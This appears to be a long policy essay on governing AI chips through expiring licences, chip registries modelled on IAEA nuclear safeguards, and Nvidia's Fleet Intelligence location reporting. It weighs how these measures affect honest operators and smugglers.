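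A chip does not have to stop completely when its licence runs out. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licensing as a pause button for AI development, and allows for either a shutdown or a severe slowdown once a chip has used up its budget. Another option is to leave each chip running but cut its fast connections to other chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses encrypted links that could limit how many chips work together.

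Whether the chips halt or only slow down affects what honest and dishonest holders lose. If the 60 missing chips halt, a buyer in Shenzhen can't use them, but an honest operator whose router has failed can't serve customers on them either. The halt is reversible, because a halted chip still accepts a new licence. If the chips slow to a tenth of their speed, the buyer gets the work of six chips, and the honest operator may be able to keep a small service going.

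Cutting the connections between servers affects training more than other uses. Training a large model takes many chips that constantly exchange results, so 1,000 chips that can communicate only within their own eight-chip servers are nearly useless for it. The same servers can still answer users' questions with any model that fits on eight chips. An honest cloud company might therefore keep most of its business, but a smuggler's customer who only wants to run existing models could carry on too. That could be acceptable to a treaty body that limits training, but probably not to an export agency that wants smuggled chips to be worthless.

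An issuer could apply the limits in stages. When a licence ran out, the chip would lose its fast connections, and it would halt a month later if the holder still had not explained why the chip had stopped reporting. Officials could investigate during that month. A smuggler would also get an extra month of limited use, but that seems acceptable if it avoids shutting down an honest company because of a cable fault.

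### A 10-day failure of the renewal service

Communication can also fail at the issuer's end. Suppose all 1,000 chips in Malaysia hold 30-day licences and each renews on the day its licence runs out, with renewal dates spread evenly so that about 33 chips renew each day. If the renewal service fails for 10 days, about 33 more chips stop each day, and by the end 333 are idle, a third of the site. The operator has done nothing wrong but loses about a sixth of the work he would have sold in those 10 days. He may lose more, since the first 33 chips to stop could interrupt a training run that uses all 1,000.

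Earlier renewal prevents this. Suppose each chip requests a new 30-day licence when 15 days remain on the old one. Until the service fails, every working chip has between 15 and 30 days left. After a 10-day outage, even the chip that was closest to renewal has 5 days left, so no chip stops working.

More generally, let a licence last *L* days, let chips renew with *r* days left, and let the service fail for *F* days. If *F* is no longer than *r*, no chip stops. If *F* lies between *r* and *L*, then

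share of chips that stop = (*F* − *r*) / (*L* − *r*)

| Length of failure | Chips stopped, renewing on the last day | Chips stopped, renewing 15 days early |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 167 | 0 |
| 10 days | 333 | 0 |
| 15 days | 500 | 0 |
| 20 days | 667 | 333 |
| 30 days | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Early renewal adds little work for the issuer. It handles twice as many requests, and it needs enough capacity to clear a queue because 667 chips request licences at once after a 10-day failure. The new licence also has to replace the time left on the old one. If that time were added to the new licence, a smuggler could leave with chips licensed for 45 days.

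The even spread of renewal dates also matters. If an operator installed every chip on the same morning, all the chips would be due for renewal on the same day. Without early renewal, a 10-day failure would then have a one-in-three chance of stopping the whole site. The issuer can avoid this by giving the chips first licences of different lengths.

Restarts are harder to deal with. In Petrie's 2025 hardware design, the allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power. The main version also ties the next licence to a random number that the chip generates after it restarts, so the operator can't keep a spare licence. If the power failed in Malaysia for a minute during those 10 days, all 1,000 chips would stop, however much time they had left. For a broken network, Petrie proposes licences that last for days and other delivery routes, such as satellite links or a courier with a storage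 device. These help when the cable is at fault, but not when the issuer can't sign licences. A courier also can't show that the chip is near Singapore, so somebody would have to decide whether to trust an operator who says his network is down.

Longer licences would be the simplest protection against outages, and export agencies can accept them. With 90-day licences renewed at the halfway point, the service could be down for six weeks without stopping a chip that stayed switched on, and a smuggler would get at most 5% of a chip's working life. Long licences are riskier for a treaty body that wants to prevent even one dangerous training run, because 90 days may be enough to finish one.

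### One issuer or several

A renewal service is a tempting target because every licensed chip depends on it. A thief who copied the issuer's signing key could write licences for any number of smuggled chips, and an attacker who destroyed every copy of the key could permanently disable all the legitimate ones. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends backups in several places, different keys for different batches of chips, and signatures from several independent parties on each licence.

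Requiring several issuers to sign each licence protects against key theft, but it can make outages more common. Suppose there are three issuers, and each is out of action 1% of the time, independently of the others. If a licence needs all three signatures, renewals fail about 3% of the time. If any one signature is enough, renewals almost never fail, but a thief needs only one key. If two of the three are required, renewals fail about 0.03% of the time and a thief needs two keys. This works well as long as the issuers do not all run the same software and fail together. Someone with the chip maker's firmware-signing key could still write firmware that ignores licences, so firmware would need several signatures too.

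Having several issuers protects less well against coercion. A government that controls renewals could let a foreign company's licences lapse over a trade dispute unrelated to smuggling. Congress seems aware of the danger, since the Chip Security Act avoids directing Commerce to require kill switches. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system of this kind would have "significant potential for abuse", and suggest that a licence might need signatures from several governments, or from any one of a group.

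If every government must sign, each can shut down everyone else's chips by refusing. If any one signature is enough, Malaysia could keep its companies' chips running through a quarrel with Washington, but China, if it belonged to the group, could license smuggled chips. A majority rule would fall between these, and a treaty body might be able to agree on one. But the United States has little reason to share a power over exports that it already holds alone, so the multi-issuer reply mostly describes a system that BIS would be unlikely to build.

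Region locks carry the same danger, since whoever runs the landmarks can stop answering a particular chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could contact landmarks anonymously, but note that a landmark's owner might ignore every anonymous request.

### Hospitals and power grids

A cloud company's chips may run software for a hospital or an electricity network, which would be harmed if the company stopped reporting and its chips shut down. O'Gara and colleagues warn that successful attacks could do serious harm once AI is part of essential services. A fault in the mechanism could cause the same harm without an attack.

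A chip can't make an exception for hospitals, because it can't detect how its results are used. Petrie and colleagues instead propose that a chip should return to a baseline set of rules when its licence lapses. Under these rules, small groups of chips could keep working, and so could programs that the authorities had signed as safe. A hospital that needed only one server would be unaffected. This is the best reply to the objection, but it has drawbacks. Petrie and colleagues say that the baseline would be hard to correct later, because nobody could force users to update it, and that an approval might turn out to cover a dangerous model. People who bought smuggled chips could also keep using them under the baseline rules.

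Long licences help here mainly by giving people time. If a hospital had 45 days' warning that its operator's chips would stop, it could move the work to another company. But the operator may not want to pass the warning on. An issuer could require operators to name the essential services that run on their chips, then warn those services itself when renewals stop.

### Chips that cannot enforce a licence

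None of this affects a chip running old firmware, and the owners of chips already smuggled into China have no reason to install an update that would disable those chips. Governments have more influence over licensed buyers. Petrie (2024) suggests that regulators could compel the update or make it a condition of favourable treatment for future purchases, and that the maker could tie the warranty to it. The chip could then prove by attestation that it had installed the update and could not return to the old firmware.

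That would probably work on a company that plans to keep buying from Nvidia, but it would do nothing about an operator in Malaysia who means to sell his chips and disappear. Until most chips in use can enforce licences, the ones that can't would also fetch a higher price on the black market, so smuggling would shift towards older models. These are slower, which is some gain, and they would become scarcer as they wore out.

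A treaty body cannot rely on replacement alone, because a state that makes its own chips can leave the limits out. Petrie and colleagues accept that such a state could gradually withdraw from an agreement this way, and say the treaty body would need to monitor the factories as well as the chips.

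## The case for making the holder account for every chip

Inspectors can still count a chip that is too old to enforce a licence, so some researchers who study AI treaties borrow a rule from nuclear arms control. Under this rule, anyone who declares a chip must be able to show where it is. If they can't, the treaty body or export agency doesn't have to prove where the chip went. It records a finding against the holder whether the chip was stolen, lost or sold to China.

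Car hire works similarly. A customer who can't return the car has to answer for it, and the hire firm doesn't need to prove that he sold it. When 60 chips in Malaysia stop reporting, the verifier can only guess why, but the operator can go to the rack and look. Because the operator can find out more easily, the rule makes that the operator's job.

### Paragraph 19

The model for this approach is the safeguards system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't using their civilian nuclear material to make them. Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states sign agreements with the agency that follow a standard IAEA text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153.

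Paragraph 19 of that text lets the agency's Board of Governors, made up of member states, act if the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board's main option is to report the country to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. It can also suspend the agency's assistance and ask for supplied material back. Before doing any of this, it must consider how much assurance the safeguards have given so far and allow the country "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it.

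The double negative is deliberate. *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022) explains why, relying on a history of the negotiations written by US participants. The negotiators doubted that the agency could ever prove diversion, because inspectors were unlikely to find a bomb and would at best find signs of work on one. They therefore let the Board act when suspicion remained after the agency had done what it could.

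Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sums up the principle as "guilty until verified innocent", but adds that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is milder in practice. It does not report every anomaly or refusal to the Security Council, and seems to reserve this for cases with fairly clear evidence of a serious violation. Carlson counts six countries that the IAEA's Board of Governors had found non-compliant by June 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. South Korea and Egypt had also failed to declare some of their nuclear material or activities. The Board considered those breaches very serious but did not find either country non-compliant. Carlson notes that poor training and weak regulators were evident in both.

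Carlson's own reading of the law is also weaker than the slogan. If a country fails to declare something, the agency first presumes that this may be part of a diversion, and the country has to show otherwise. But the agency must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation, and the Board can't infer diversion merely because it doesn't know what the material was for. It needs enough evidence to think diversion more likely than not. However, a country that blocks a special inspection (one beyond the routine visits) breaks its agreement by doing so, and the Board does not have to reach any view on diversion.

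For chips, this supports a more moderate rule than treating every gap as a violation. The holder would have to explain any gap, and refusing to explain or to allow a count would itself be a breach. If an operator cooperates fully but still can't find a few chips, the nuclear cases suggest that a board would judge the gap by how many were missing and why.

### What a broken camera means

The agency can't keep inspectors beside every container of uranium, so it counts the material once and then watches it. The standard text calls the result continuity of knowledge. Suppose inspectors count 100 containers in a storeroom on 1 March, seal them and leave a camera on the door. On 1 June they find the seals intact, and the footage shows that nobody went in. They can conclude, without opening any containers, that the March count still holds.

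If the camera failed on 10 April, inspectors can no longer rely on it to show that the March count still holds. They may be fairly sure that a fuse blew, but sabotage would leave the same gap in the footage. Unless the seals are enough on their own, they have to count again. At a large plant, according to an IAEA publication that Baker cites, a full count can take up to ten inspectors between 7 and 14 days. Plants often have to stop work during the count.

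The recount follows from the gap, whatever its cause, and does not imply wrongdoing. The operator is in trouble only if the numbers don't match or he won't let the inspectors in. A policy for chips could copy this sequence. The agency could ask to see the chips without first deciding whether the operator's story about the cable was true, and the operator would not have to feel insulted by the request.

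Unlike uranium, chips can identify themselves again from a distance, which makes them easier to recount. The 940 chips in Malaysia that resumed responding and signed fresh challenges have in effect been recounted, so inspectors need to look for only 60. The new signatures don't show what the chips did during the days of silence. That is probably acceptable to an export agency that cares mainly about where chips are, but less so to a treaty body that limits training, since a silent cluster could have trained a banned model without being moved.

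### Iran's cameras

When surveillance ended in Iran, inspectors could not make up for the loss with a recount. The IAEA's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency* came into force in May 1974. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2006, and over the next four years Security Council resolutions required it to suspend uranium enrichment and cooperate fully with the agency's investigation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), Iran did not comply with most of the resolutions' demands. Iran accepted closer monitoring under the nuclear deal of July 2015, which put cameras in places the 1974 agreement did not cover, such as the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

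The United States left the deal in 2018, and from February 2021 Iran withheld the footage. In June 2022, the same week the Board criticised it over uranium traces at undeclared sites, Iran removed 27 cameras. About 40 cameras required by the safeguards agreement stayed in place, so inspectors could still check the declared uranium. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, warned that within three or four weeks the agency would be unable to reconstruct the record of everything else. It later told the Board that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, some centrifuge parts, heavy water and uranium concentrate.

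Counting could not repair this, because inspectors can count the centrifuges in a declared hall but can't work out how many a workshop built unmonitored and sent elsewhere. The chips in Malaysia are an easier case because the exporter shipped a known total of 1,000, so a count of 940 means that 60 are missing. A country that makes its own chips is in Iran's position. If monitoring of its factories lapses for six months, a later count of the chips in its data centres won't show how many it made in that time.

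Governments condemned the removal of the cameras, but the Board did not immediately find Iran non-compliant. The 1974 agreement covers nuclear material, while the cameras monitored equipment under a deal that the United States had already abandoned. The Board made its next finding against Iran in June 2025, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, because Iran had failed for years to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites the following day, the United States joined in nine days later, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. In November 2025 inspectors still could not verify Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, which they had estimated at about 440 kilograms before the bombing. The Board demanded that Iran account for it without delay.

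The case suggests that a lapse in monitoring counts against a state only if the agreement covers whatever the inspectors were monitoring. A treaty that required states to account for chips in data centres, but left the monitoring of chip factories to a voluntary side deal, would have the same gap. The 2025 finding also did not bring the uranium back into the inspectors' view, and a finding about missing chips would likewise only settle who had to answer for them.

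### A registry, a deadline and a count

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) apply the principle to AI in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper. A state that is breaking an agreement may hide the violation by refusing to cooperate with inspectors. They suggest that a treaty could treat the refusal as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and could also make it a procedural violation. They describe a registry of individual chips as helpful for verification, though not strictly necessary.

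Baker (2023) sketches how chip accounts might work, to demonstrate feasibility rather than to propose a policy. States would report each cutting-edge AI chip's location, specifications and unique identifier to an international body. They could keep data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, stores and disposal plants, or in transit between them for a limited time. A chip in an unlisted warehouse would be a breach even if it was switched off, so inspectors would not have to show what anyone had used it for.

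Most of the parts of such a system have a counterpart in the nuclear text.

| Nuclear rule in INFCIRC/153 | Possible rule for chips |
|---|---|
| The state keeps accounts for each area that holds material | The holder's registry entry lists each chip's serial number and declared site |
| The state reports changes in stock within 30 days of the end of the month | The holder gives notice before moving a chip or sending it for repair |
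| The state reports an unusual loss above an agreed limit without delay | The holder reports a theft or unexplained loss at once |
| The agency can ask for clarification and then make a special inspection | The agency sets a date for an explanation and then counts the chips |
| The duty ends when the material is irrecoverable or another state takes responsibility | The duty ends when a disposal plant confirms destruction or a new holder confirms receipt |

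The United States already applies part of this requirement to some foreign companies. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS's general record-keeping rules do not cover inventory logs, but data centres in its Validated End User programme, which approves them in advance to receive controlled chips, must keep such logs and report twice a year. BIS could extend the requirement to other licence holders.

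The rule might apply like this to the 60 chips that did not come back after the Malaysian outage. On day 10 the agency asks the operator to account for each of them by day 30. He shows that 12 are at a repair depot, which confirms their serial numbers. Another 30 were in a spare rack that nobody had switched back on, and they sign fresh challenges once the rack has power. He produces 10 burnt-out chips, which an inspector matches to the registry. He can't find the remaining 8.

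On day 30 the agency records 8 chips as unaccounted for, without claiming that the operator smuggled them. A police report of a burglary should reduce the penalty, but the finding would stand because he was responsible for the chips. If he had refused to let the inspector in, the agency would have recorded the refusal instead, and all 18 chips that neither a fresh signature nor a depot had confirmed would have remained unresolved.

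The IAEA schedules routine inspections every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. By the same reasoning, the deadline for accounting for chips would depend on how long a diverted cluster needs to do something the agreement forbids. If 90 days is enough to finish a dangerous training run, a treaty body that allows 60 days for an explanation and another 30 to arrange a count will act too late. An exporter's regulator is under less time pressure, since the harm from a chip in Shenzhen builds up gradually.

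When the explanation is doubtful, Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe steps. The inspecting side would first ask for clarification, then investigate the particular site or people in more depth, and then use more intrusive checks than it normally could. In an extreme case, it could demand that some or all of the holder's clusters shut down during the investigation. The last step is a partial penalty, or one imposed with some probability, meant to stop a state from combining many small ambiguous violations into a large one. None of these steps requires proof of diversion, but a first missed report would not bring immediate punishment.

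The paper also considers how to judge whether a government was involved when a company loses chips. A host government ought to notice trouble on its own territory sooner than an international inspector would. If Malaysia reports the 8 missing chips before anyone asks, suspicion falls on the operator. If it says nothing and inspectors find the gap, Malaysia comes under suspicion too.

### Chips compared with plutonium

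Chips are much easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because they can be counted exactly. A plant that handles plutonium as powder and liquid can only measure its total approximately, so the International Atomic Energy Agency has to state the "material unaccounted for" with a margin of error. If a plant processes 800 kilograms a year and can measure to within 1%, a shortfall of 8 kilograms might be only a measurement error, but 8 kilograms is also the agency's estimate of the plutonium needed for one bomb.

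They are also far more numerous. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone. A database can hold 4 million serial numbers without difficulty, but inspectors can't visit that many chips, so they would have to sample. Baker gives a formula for how many they need. If *M* chips out of *N* are missing and inspectors want a probability *p* of picking at least one of them, the sample size is

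*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *M*/*N*)

Baker's lower estimate is that a serious treaty violation needs 10,000 chips running for a year. If 10,000 are missing out of 4 million, a random sample of 920 gives a 90% chance of picking one that the holder can't produce. If only 60 are missing, the sample has to be about 153,500 for the same chance. Random sampling therefore suits a treaty body worried about large diversions, but it doesn't help an export agency much with small ones. The agency would depend on the chips' own reports to find the right building.

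The figure of 10,000 dates from 2023, and newer chips each do more work, so the number of chips that matters has probably fallen. The limit also has to apply to a whole country. If it were 10,000 chips and each site could lose 60 without being questioned, a state with 200 sites could quietly remove 12,000. INFCIRC/153 lets the IAEA and a state agree on a limit above which the state must report a loss immediately. A chip treaty could have one too, provided that somebody added up the losses below it.

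Resale is a harder problem. Under INFCIRC/153, when nuclear material goes abroad, the IAEA stops holding the sender to account once the receiving state has taken responsibility, so a government is always responsible for the material. Chips, however, pass between companies. Avellar and Grunewald describe a market with a few large distributors and a diffuse network of small resellers. A reseller in Singapore could enter itself in the registry as the holder of 500 chips, sell them and dissolve, so that any finding about the missing chips would be against a company that no longer existed.

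Keeping the seller responsible until the new holder confirms receipt would not solve this, because the reseller would willingly confirm. A better safeguard would be to limit who can become a holder, for instance to companies that put up a deposit or own the data centre where the chips will run. Under a treaty, the state would be responsible for every company on its territory, as it is for nuclear plants, and so would have its own reasons to keep such resellers out.

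Obsolescence reduces the accounting burden in the long run. Plutonium stays dangerous for thousands of years, but a chip with a five-year working life can leave the registry after that, or once newer models have made it unimportant. Baker suggests that a treaty could require states to store old chips for a time before disposing of them, so that any stolen during disposal would be worth little. Obsolescence also makes delay harmful, because if a chip is missing for a year while lawyers argue, its new owner has already had a fifth of its useful life.

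The nuclear record is encouraging for declared sites. Baker finds no case of a state trying to divert a militarily significant amount of material from a plant under these agreements. States that wanted a bomb tended to build secret plants instead, as Iraq did before 1991. By analogy, a registry would make it risky to take chips out of a licensed data centre, and smugglers would turn to chips that had never entered one. The registry would do nothing about the hundreds of thousands of chips already in China.

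### Whether a state would accept the rule

A government might well object to a rule that counts an inspector's uncertainty against it. Its chips could stop reporting because a ship's anchor cut a cable or a rival cut it on purpose. The IAEA's text offers some protection, since the Board must hear the state's explanation first. If a state has to restrict access in unusual circumstances, such as a serious safety problem, the text also requires the state and the agency to agree promptly on another way to do the check. Carlson notes that no state had used this provision by 2022.

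The better protection is to define the breach as failing to produce the chips when inspectors come to count them. If a missed report were itself a breach, anyone able to cut a cable could put a state in violation. Under this definition, a state that still has its chips can always clear itself by letting inspectors count them.

Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has accepted a rule of this kind, which is some evidence that governments can tolerate it. But the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty took on no such duty, and they are a closer parallel, because an AI treaty would have to bind the United States and China, which between them have most of the advanced chips. When the United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits on their own weapons, they exchanged data, inspected each other under quotas, and took disputes to joint commissions rather than to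 an outside board that could declare one of them in breach. Baker and colleagues recommend a standing commission of this sort to clear up ambiguities.

The two superpowers agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which was surely harder than listing data centres. They accepted this because each wanted the same information from the other, and a chip registry would offer the same exchange. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting chips would cost the world economy about 0.006% of its output in interrupted work, compared with 0.002% for nuclear inspections. His assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, so cost is unlikely to prevent an agreement. But he thinks states will probably be less willing to pay for verification while they consider AI a lower priority than nuclear weapons.

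Choosing who decides would probably cause more trouble. The 2025 vote on Iran split the Board, and a body on which Washington and Beijing both sat would split more often. It would help to separate the finding from the response. Inspectors could count the chips and report, without a vote, that 8 are missing. Members would vote only on how to respond, and could consider the size of the loss and the holder's explanation.

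Under export controls the state's consent matters less, because the duty would fall on the company. BIS could make accounting for every chip a condition of the licence, and an operator who disliked it could decline to buy. Inspectors would still need the host government's permission to enter the building. If Malaysia, for example, refused, BIS would have to either hold the operator responsible for the government's decision or drop the count. BIS could avoid this by getting the government to agree to inspections before licensing the first shipment.

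## The case against penalties based on chip reports

Under all the approaches so far, an operator whose chips stop reporting has to answer a letter, renew an operating licence or let an inspector count the chips. Chip makers and some security specialists think this misuses the reports. Operators install reporting software to keep a data centre running, and it breaks like any other software. These critics say a fault in it should not make a customer a suspect, and that customers who fear it will can buy from another supplier. Most of them oppose tracking chips at all, so their case against penalties is partly an inference from that broader argument.

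### Fleet Intelligence, from maintenance tool to requirement

In December 2025 Nvidia announced an optional service, now called Fleet Intelligence, and presented it as a way to save energy, find hot spots and catch parts before they failed. An open-source software agent on each server sends readings to a dashboard that Nvidia hosts. The agent can read a chip's settings but not change them, and Nvidia added that its GPUs have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that Nvidia could therefore learn from the service that a GPU was in China and still be unable to switch it off.

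The finished service, which Nvidia released for free in May 2026, monitors power, temperature, memory errors and the links between chips. It also runs an attestation once a day, or whenever the operator asks, and shows the operator whether it passed. Nvidia supports this signed check only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. If the 1,000 chips in Malaysia were H100s, an older model, the dashboard would show their temperatures but no signed proof of which chips they were.

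That leaves out many of the chips that smugglers are known to have moved. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the research group C4ADS identified $13.4 million worth of A100, H100 and AD102-series GPUs on Southeast Asian trade routes between 2022 and 2025, all of them too old for the signed check.

The operator also supplies some of the location data. When he enrols a server, he gives the agent the name of its "compute zone", the group of machines in one place, and Nvidia lists the server under that name. He could enter "Johor" for a server anywhere. The software can also estimate a server's position from network delay, which might expose a false entry, but only if somebody compared the two.

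Customers see their chips' reports on their own dashboards in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. BIS can use the tool in audits, but Nvidia has not said whether BIS will get data at other times. Since version 1.5, operators have been able to request an inventory report as a PDF with Nvidia's digital signature, which would be useful to an auditor. A late audit might find less data, because operators choose how long the service keeps it. The default is 365 days, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*.

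Enrolment became less voluntary during 2026. Bloomberg reported that by the autumn, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. The requirement for foreign cloud companies followed on 30 November. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that it applies to "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out GPUs. Nvidia's figure of 100,000 GPUs includes every GPU the tool covers worldwide, including those of customers who volunteered.

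Nvidia gave no start date for the rule. It also did not say which chip models the rule covers or what happens to an operator who declines, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* also found no enforcement procedure or penalty. Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented Fleet Intelligence to senators as a way to detect diversion, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*.

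Critics can fairly complain that operators who installed the agent in May to find failing parts were agreeing to a maintenance service. By December, the same readings could help a US agency decide whether those operators were smugglers, and nobody had told them what a gap in the readings would mean.

### What Nvidia's documents say about silent servers

The agent sends the service a regular signal that it is running, and when the signal stops, the customer gets a connectivity alert. Version 1.8 added a chart of the percentage of machines online over the previous ten days. To get a server reporting again, Nvidia's *Troubleshooting* tells the operator to check that the agent is running, the network works and no firewall is blocking the connection. This advice would be the same whether the server was still in its rack or had been shipped elsewhere.

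Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes up to version 1.9, which predate the November announcement, describe no grace period or other deadline for a server that has stopped reporting to resume, and no notice to the exporter or BIS. Customers can even have the service remove machines that have been offline for a period they choose. This option is off by default, and the service keeps a record of every machine it removes.

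These features are sensible for maintenance, since a company that scraps a server in June does not want alerts about it in July, but they work badly for export control. If the Malaysian operator set the period to seven days, the 60 missing chips would drop off his main list a week after they stopped reporting, along with any that he really did scrap. An auditor who knew to ask could still find them in the removal record and the inventory report, but the tool would not have alerted anybody outside the company.

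The same release notes support the complaint about faults. They list bugs that made honest servers look missing or odd:

- A hung driver (the software that lets a server use its GPUs) could stop the agent from sending anything.
- If one GPU in a server was not visible to the software, the agent failed to register the others. A single dead chip could keep the other seven in its server off the books.
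- Enrolment failed on some servers that run the agent under Kubernetes, a common system for managing software across many machines.
- The service listed duplicate serial numbers for GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 systems.

Nvidia fixed all four faults. The last fix came in version 1.9, the newest version the notes cover, so new faults were still turning up in a mature product. An investigator who saw two chips with the same serial number might reasonably suspect forged records, but in this case the cause was a bug in the verifier's software.

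Some gaps are also deliberate but innocent. Nvidia (2026) gave the agent an offline mode that writes the readings to files on the operator's own machine. A company that rents GPUs to banks might prefer this mode, because power and utilisation readings show an outsider how busy its customers are. The company would still get the maintenance benefits, but Nvidia couldn't tell it apart from one that had never installed the agent.

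### The security objection

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington policy group, criticized the 2025 version of the Chip Security Act mainly because the United States and its allies use the same chips as everyone else. If the law put a location mechanism in every advanced chip, a hacker who found a flaw in the mechanism could locate American military and government systems. If the mechanism could also slow or stop a chip, the hacker might shut those systems down.

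The Center cites as a precedent the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while leaving the government a way to listen. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw that let users forge the part of the message meant for the government and keep their calls private even from officials. The Center describes the flaw almost the opposite way, as one that let outsiders in through the backdoor. Clipper is therefore a good example of a mandated control that determined people could evade, but a weaker example of a backdoor that endangers its users.

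The objection is strongest against the expiring licences described earlier. It is weaker against a read-only agent whose code anyone can inspect and which the operator can remove. The 2026 text of the bill also accepts audits and company declarations in place of any mechanism in the chip. Requiring operators to run reporting software still creates some risk, because the Nvidia server that collects readings from thousands of data centres is an attractive target for hackers. But that risk exists even if nobody is punished for a missing report.

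The Center also argues that even an accurate location needs context, because a chip in a Singapore server might belong to a Google or Microsoft cloud or to a Chinese shell company. Voltgrid News also reports a CSET estimate that timing methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is too rough to tell neighbouring data centres apart. An agency relying on this evidence would often not know which operator it was penalising.

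### Whether buyers would go elsewhere

The Center also warns that tracking could make American chips less appealing and lead countries to turn to other suppliers, including Chinese ones. The clearest case so far is China's reaction to the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and claims that the technology for remote shutdown was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Within two weeks Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid the H20.

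No law required tracking at the time, so the proposal alone was enough to cause trouble. It is hard to say how much of the trouble came from fear of tracking, because Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and the regulator's questions may have been a pretext for pushing them to do so.

Cloud companies in Southeast Asia and the Gulf are the buyers who matter more here, and part of what a wrongful penalty costs them can be estimated. Suppose the Malaysian operator paid $40 million for his 1,000 chips and expects to use them for five years, so they cost him $8 million a year. Suppose also that a wrongful finding would delay his next delivery by three months and lose him $4 million of business. If the chance of this is 1% a year, it costs him $40,000 a year on average, or 0.5% of his annual hardware cost, which he would hardly notice. If the chance is 25%, the average cost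 is $1 million a year, or 12.5%, and a competing chip that is slightly slower starts to look attractive.

The argument that penalties would drive buyers to rival chips is strong against a rule that penalises every network fault, but weak if the rule rarely penalises honest companies. It also assumes that buyers can find a rival chip that can do their work.

Buyers' comments suggest that many would accept reporting if it got them chips. Martin spoke to Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that the new BIS licence rules could end up "vilifying an entire region", and the rules put customers who had already passed screening through another layer of checks. But he said that if promising to install Fleet Intelligence helped his customers get approval, the company would do it. He is one seller with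 an interest in sales, and he was talking about the tool before anyone had attached a penalty to it. Still, his complaint was about delay and suspicion, and a signed report can reduce both.

Suspicion can harm a company even without a formal penalty. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, has been under American and Singaporean investigation for more than a year over possible diversion, and denies wrongdoing. In April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, the landlord of its Malaysian data centre ended its contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another cloud company. Whatever the landlord's reasons, a company known to be under investigation will have trouble finding space, credit and customers.

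A mistaken inquiry can do serious harm if it becomes public. An honest operator might need only an hour to answer a private letter about a missing report, but might lose his lease if the letter leaks. An agency that wants to send such letters freely should therefore keep them confidential until it has evidence beyond the missing report.

### Replies from supporters of tracking

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade body, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview that MIT Technology Review published in November with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill. Foster said that Nvidia's representatives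 had told him privately that the company could implement the measures, and that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this".

They never put it in writing, Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, and Foster wants the bill to pass. But less than three weeks later Nvidia announced that it would make its own location tool compulsory for foreign neoclouds, so it probably thought the technology was feasible. The association had a stronger case for calling the technology "untested". Foster's account concerns whether Nvidia can build the tracking, but the case for a penalty also depends on how often the tracking would fail at an honest site, which his account does not show.

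The more important reply is that a reporting duty without consequences affects only operators who are willing to comply. An operator who plans to sell his chips to China can leave the agent uninstalled, block it at the firewall or switch on the offline mode, and lose nothing by it. Honest operators do the work of enrolling, and the dashboard fills with chips that were never going to be diverted. Tom's Hardware made this point about the voluntary version in December 2025. Making the tool compulsory changes little unless refusing it has consequences.

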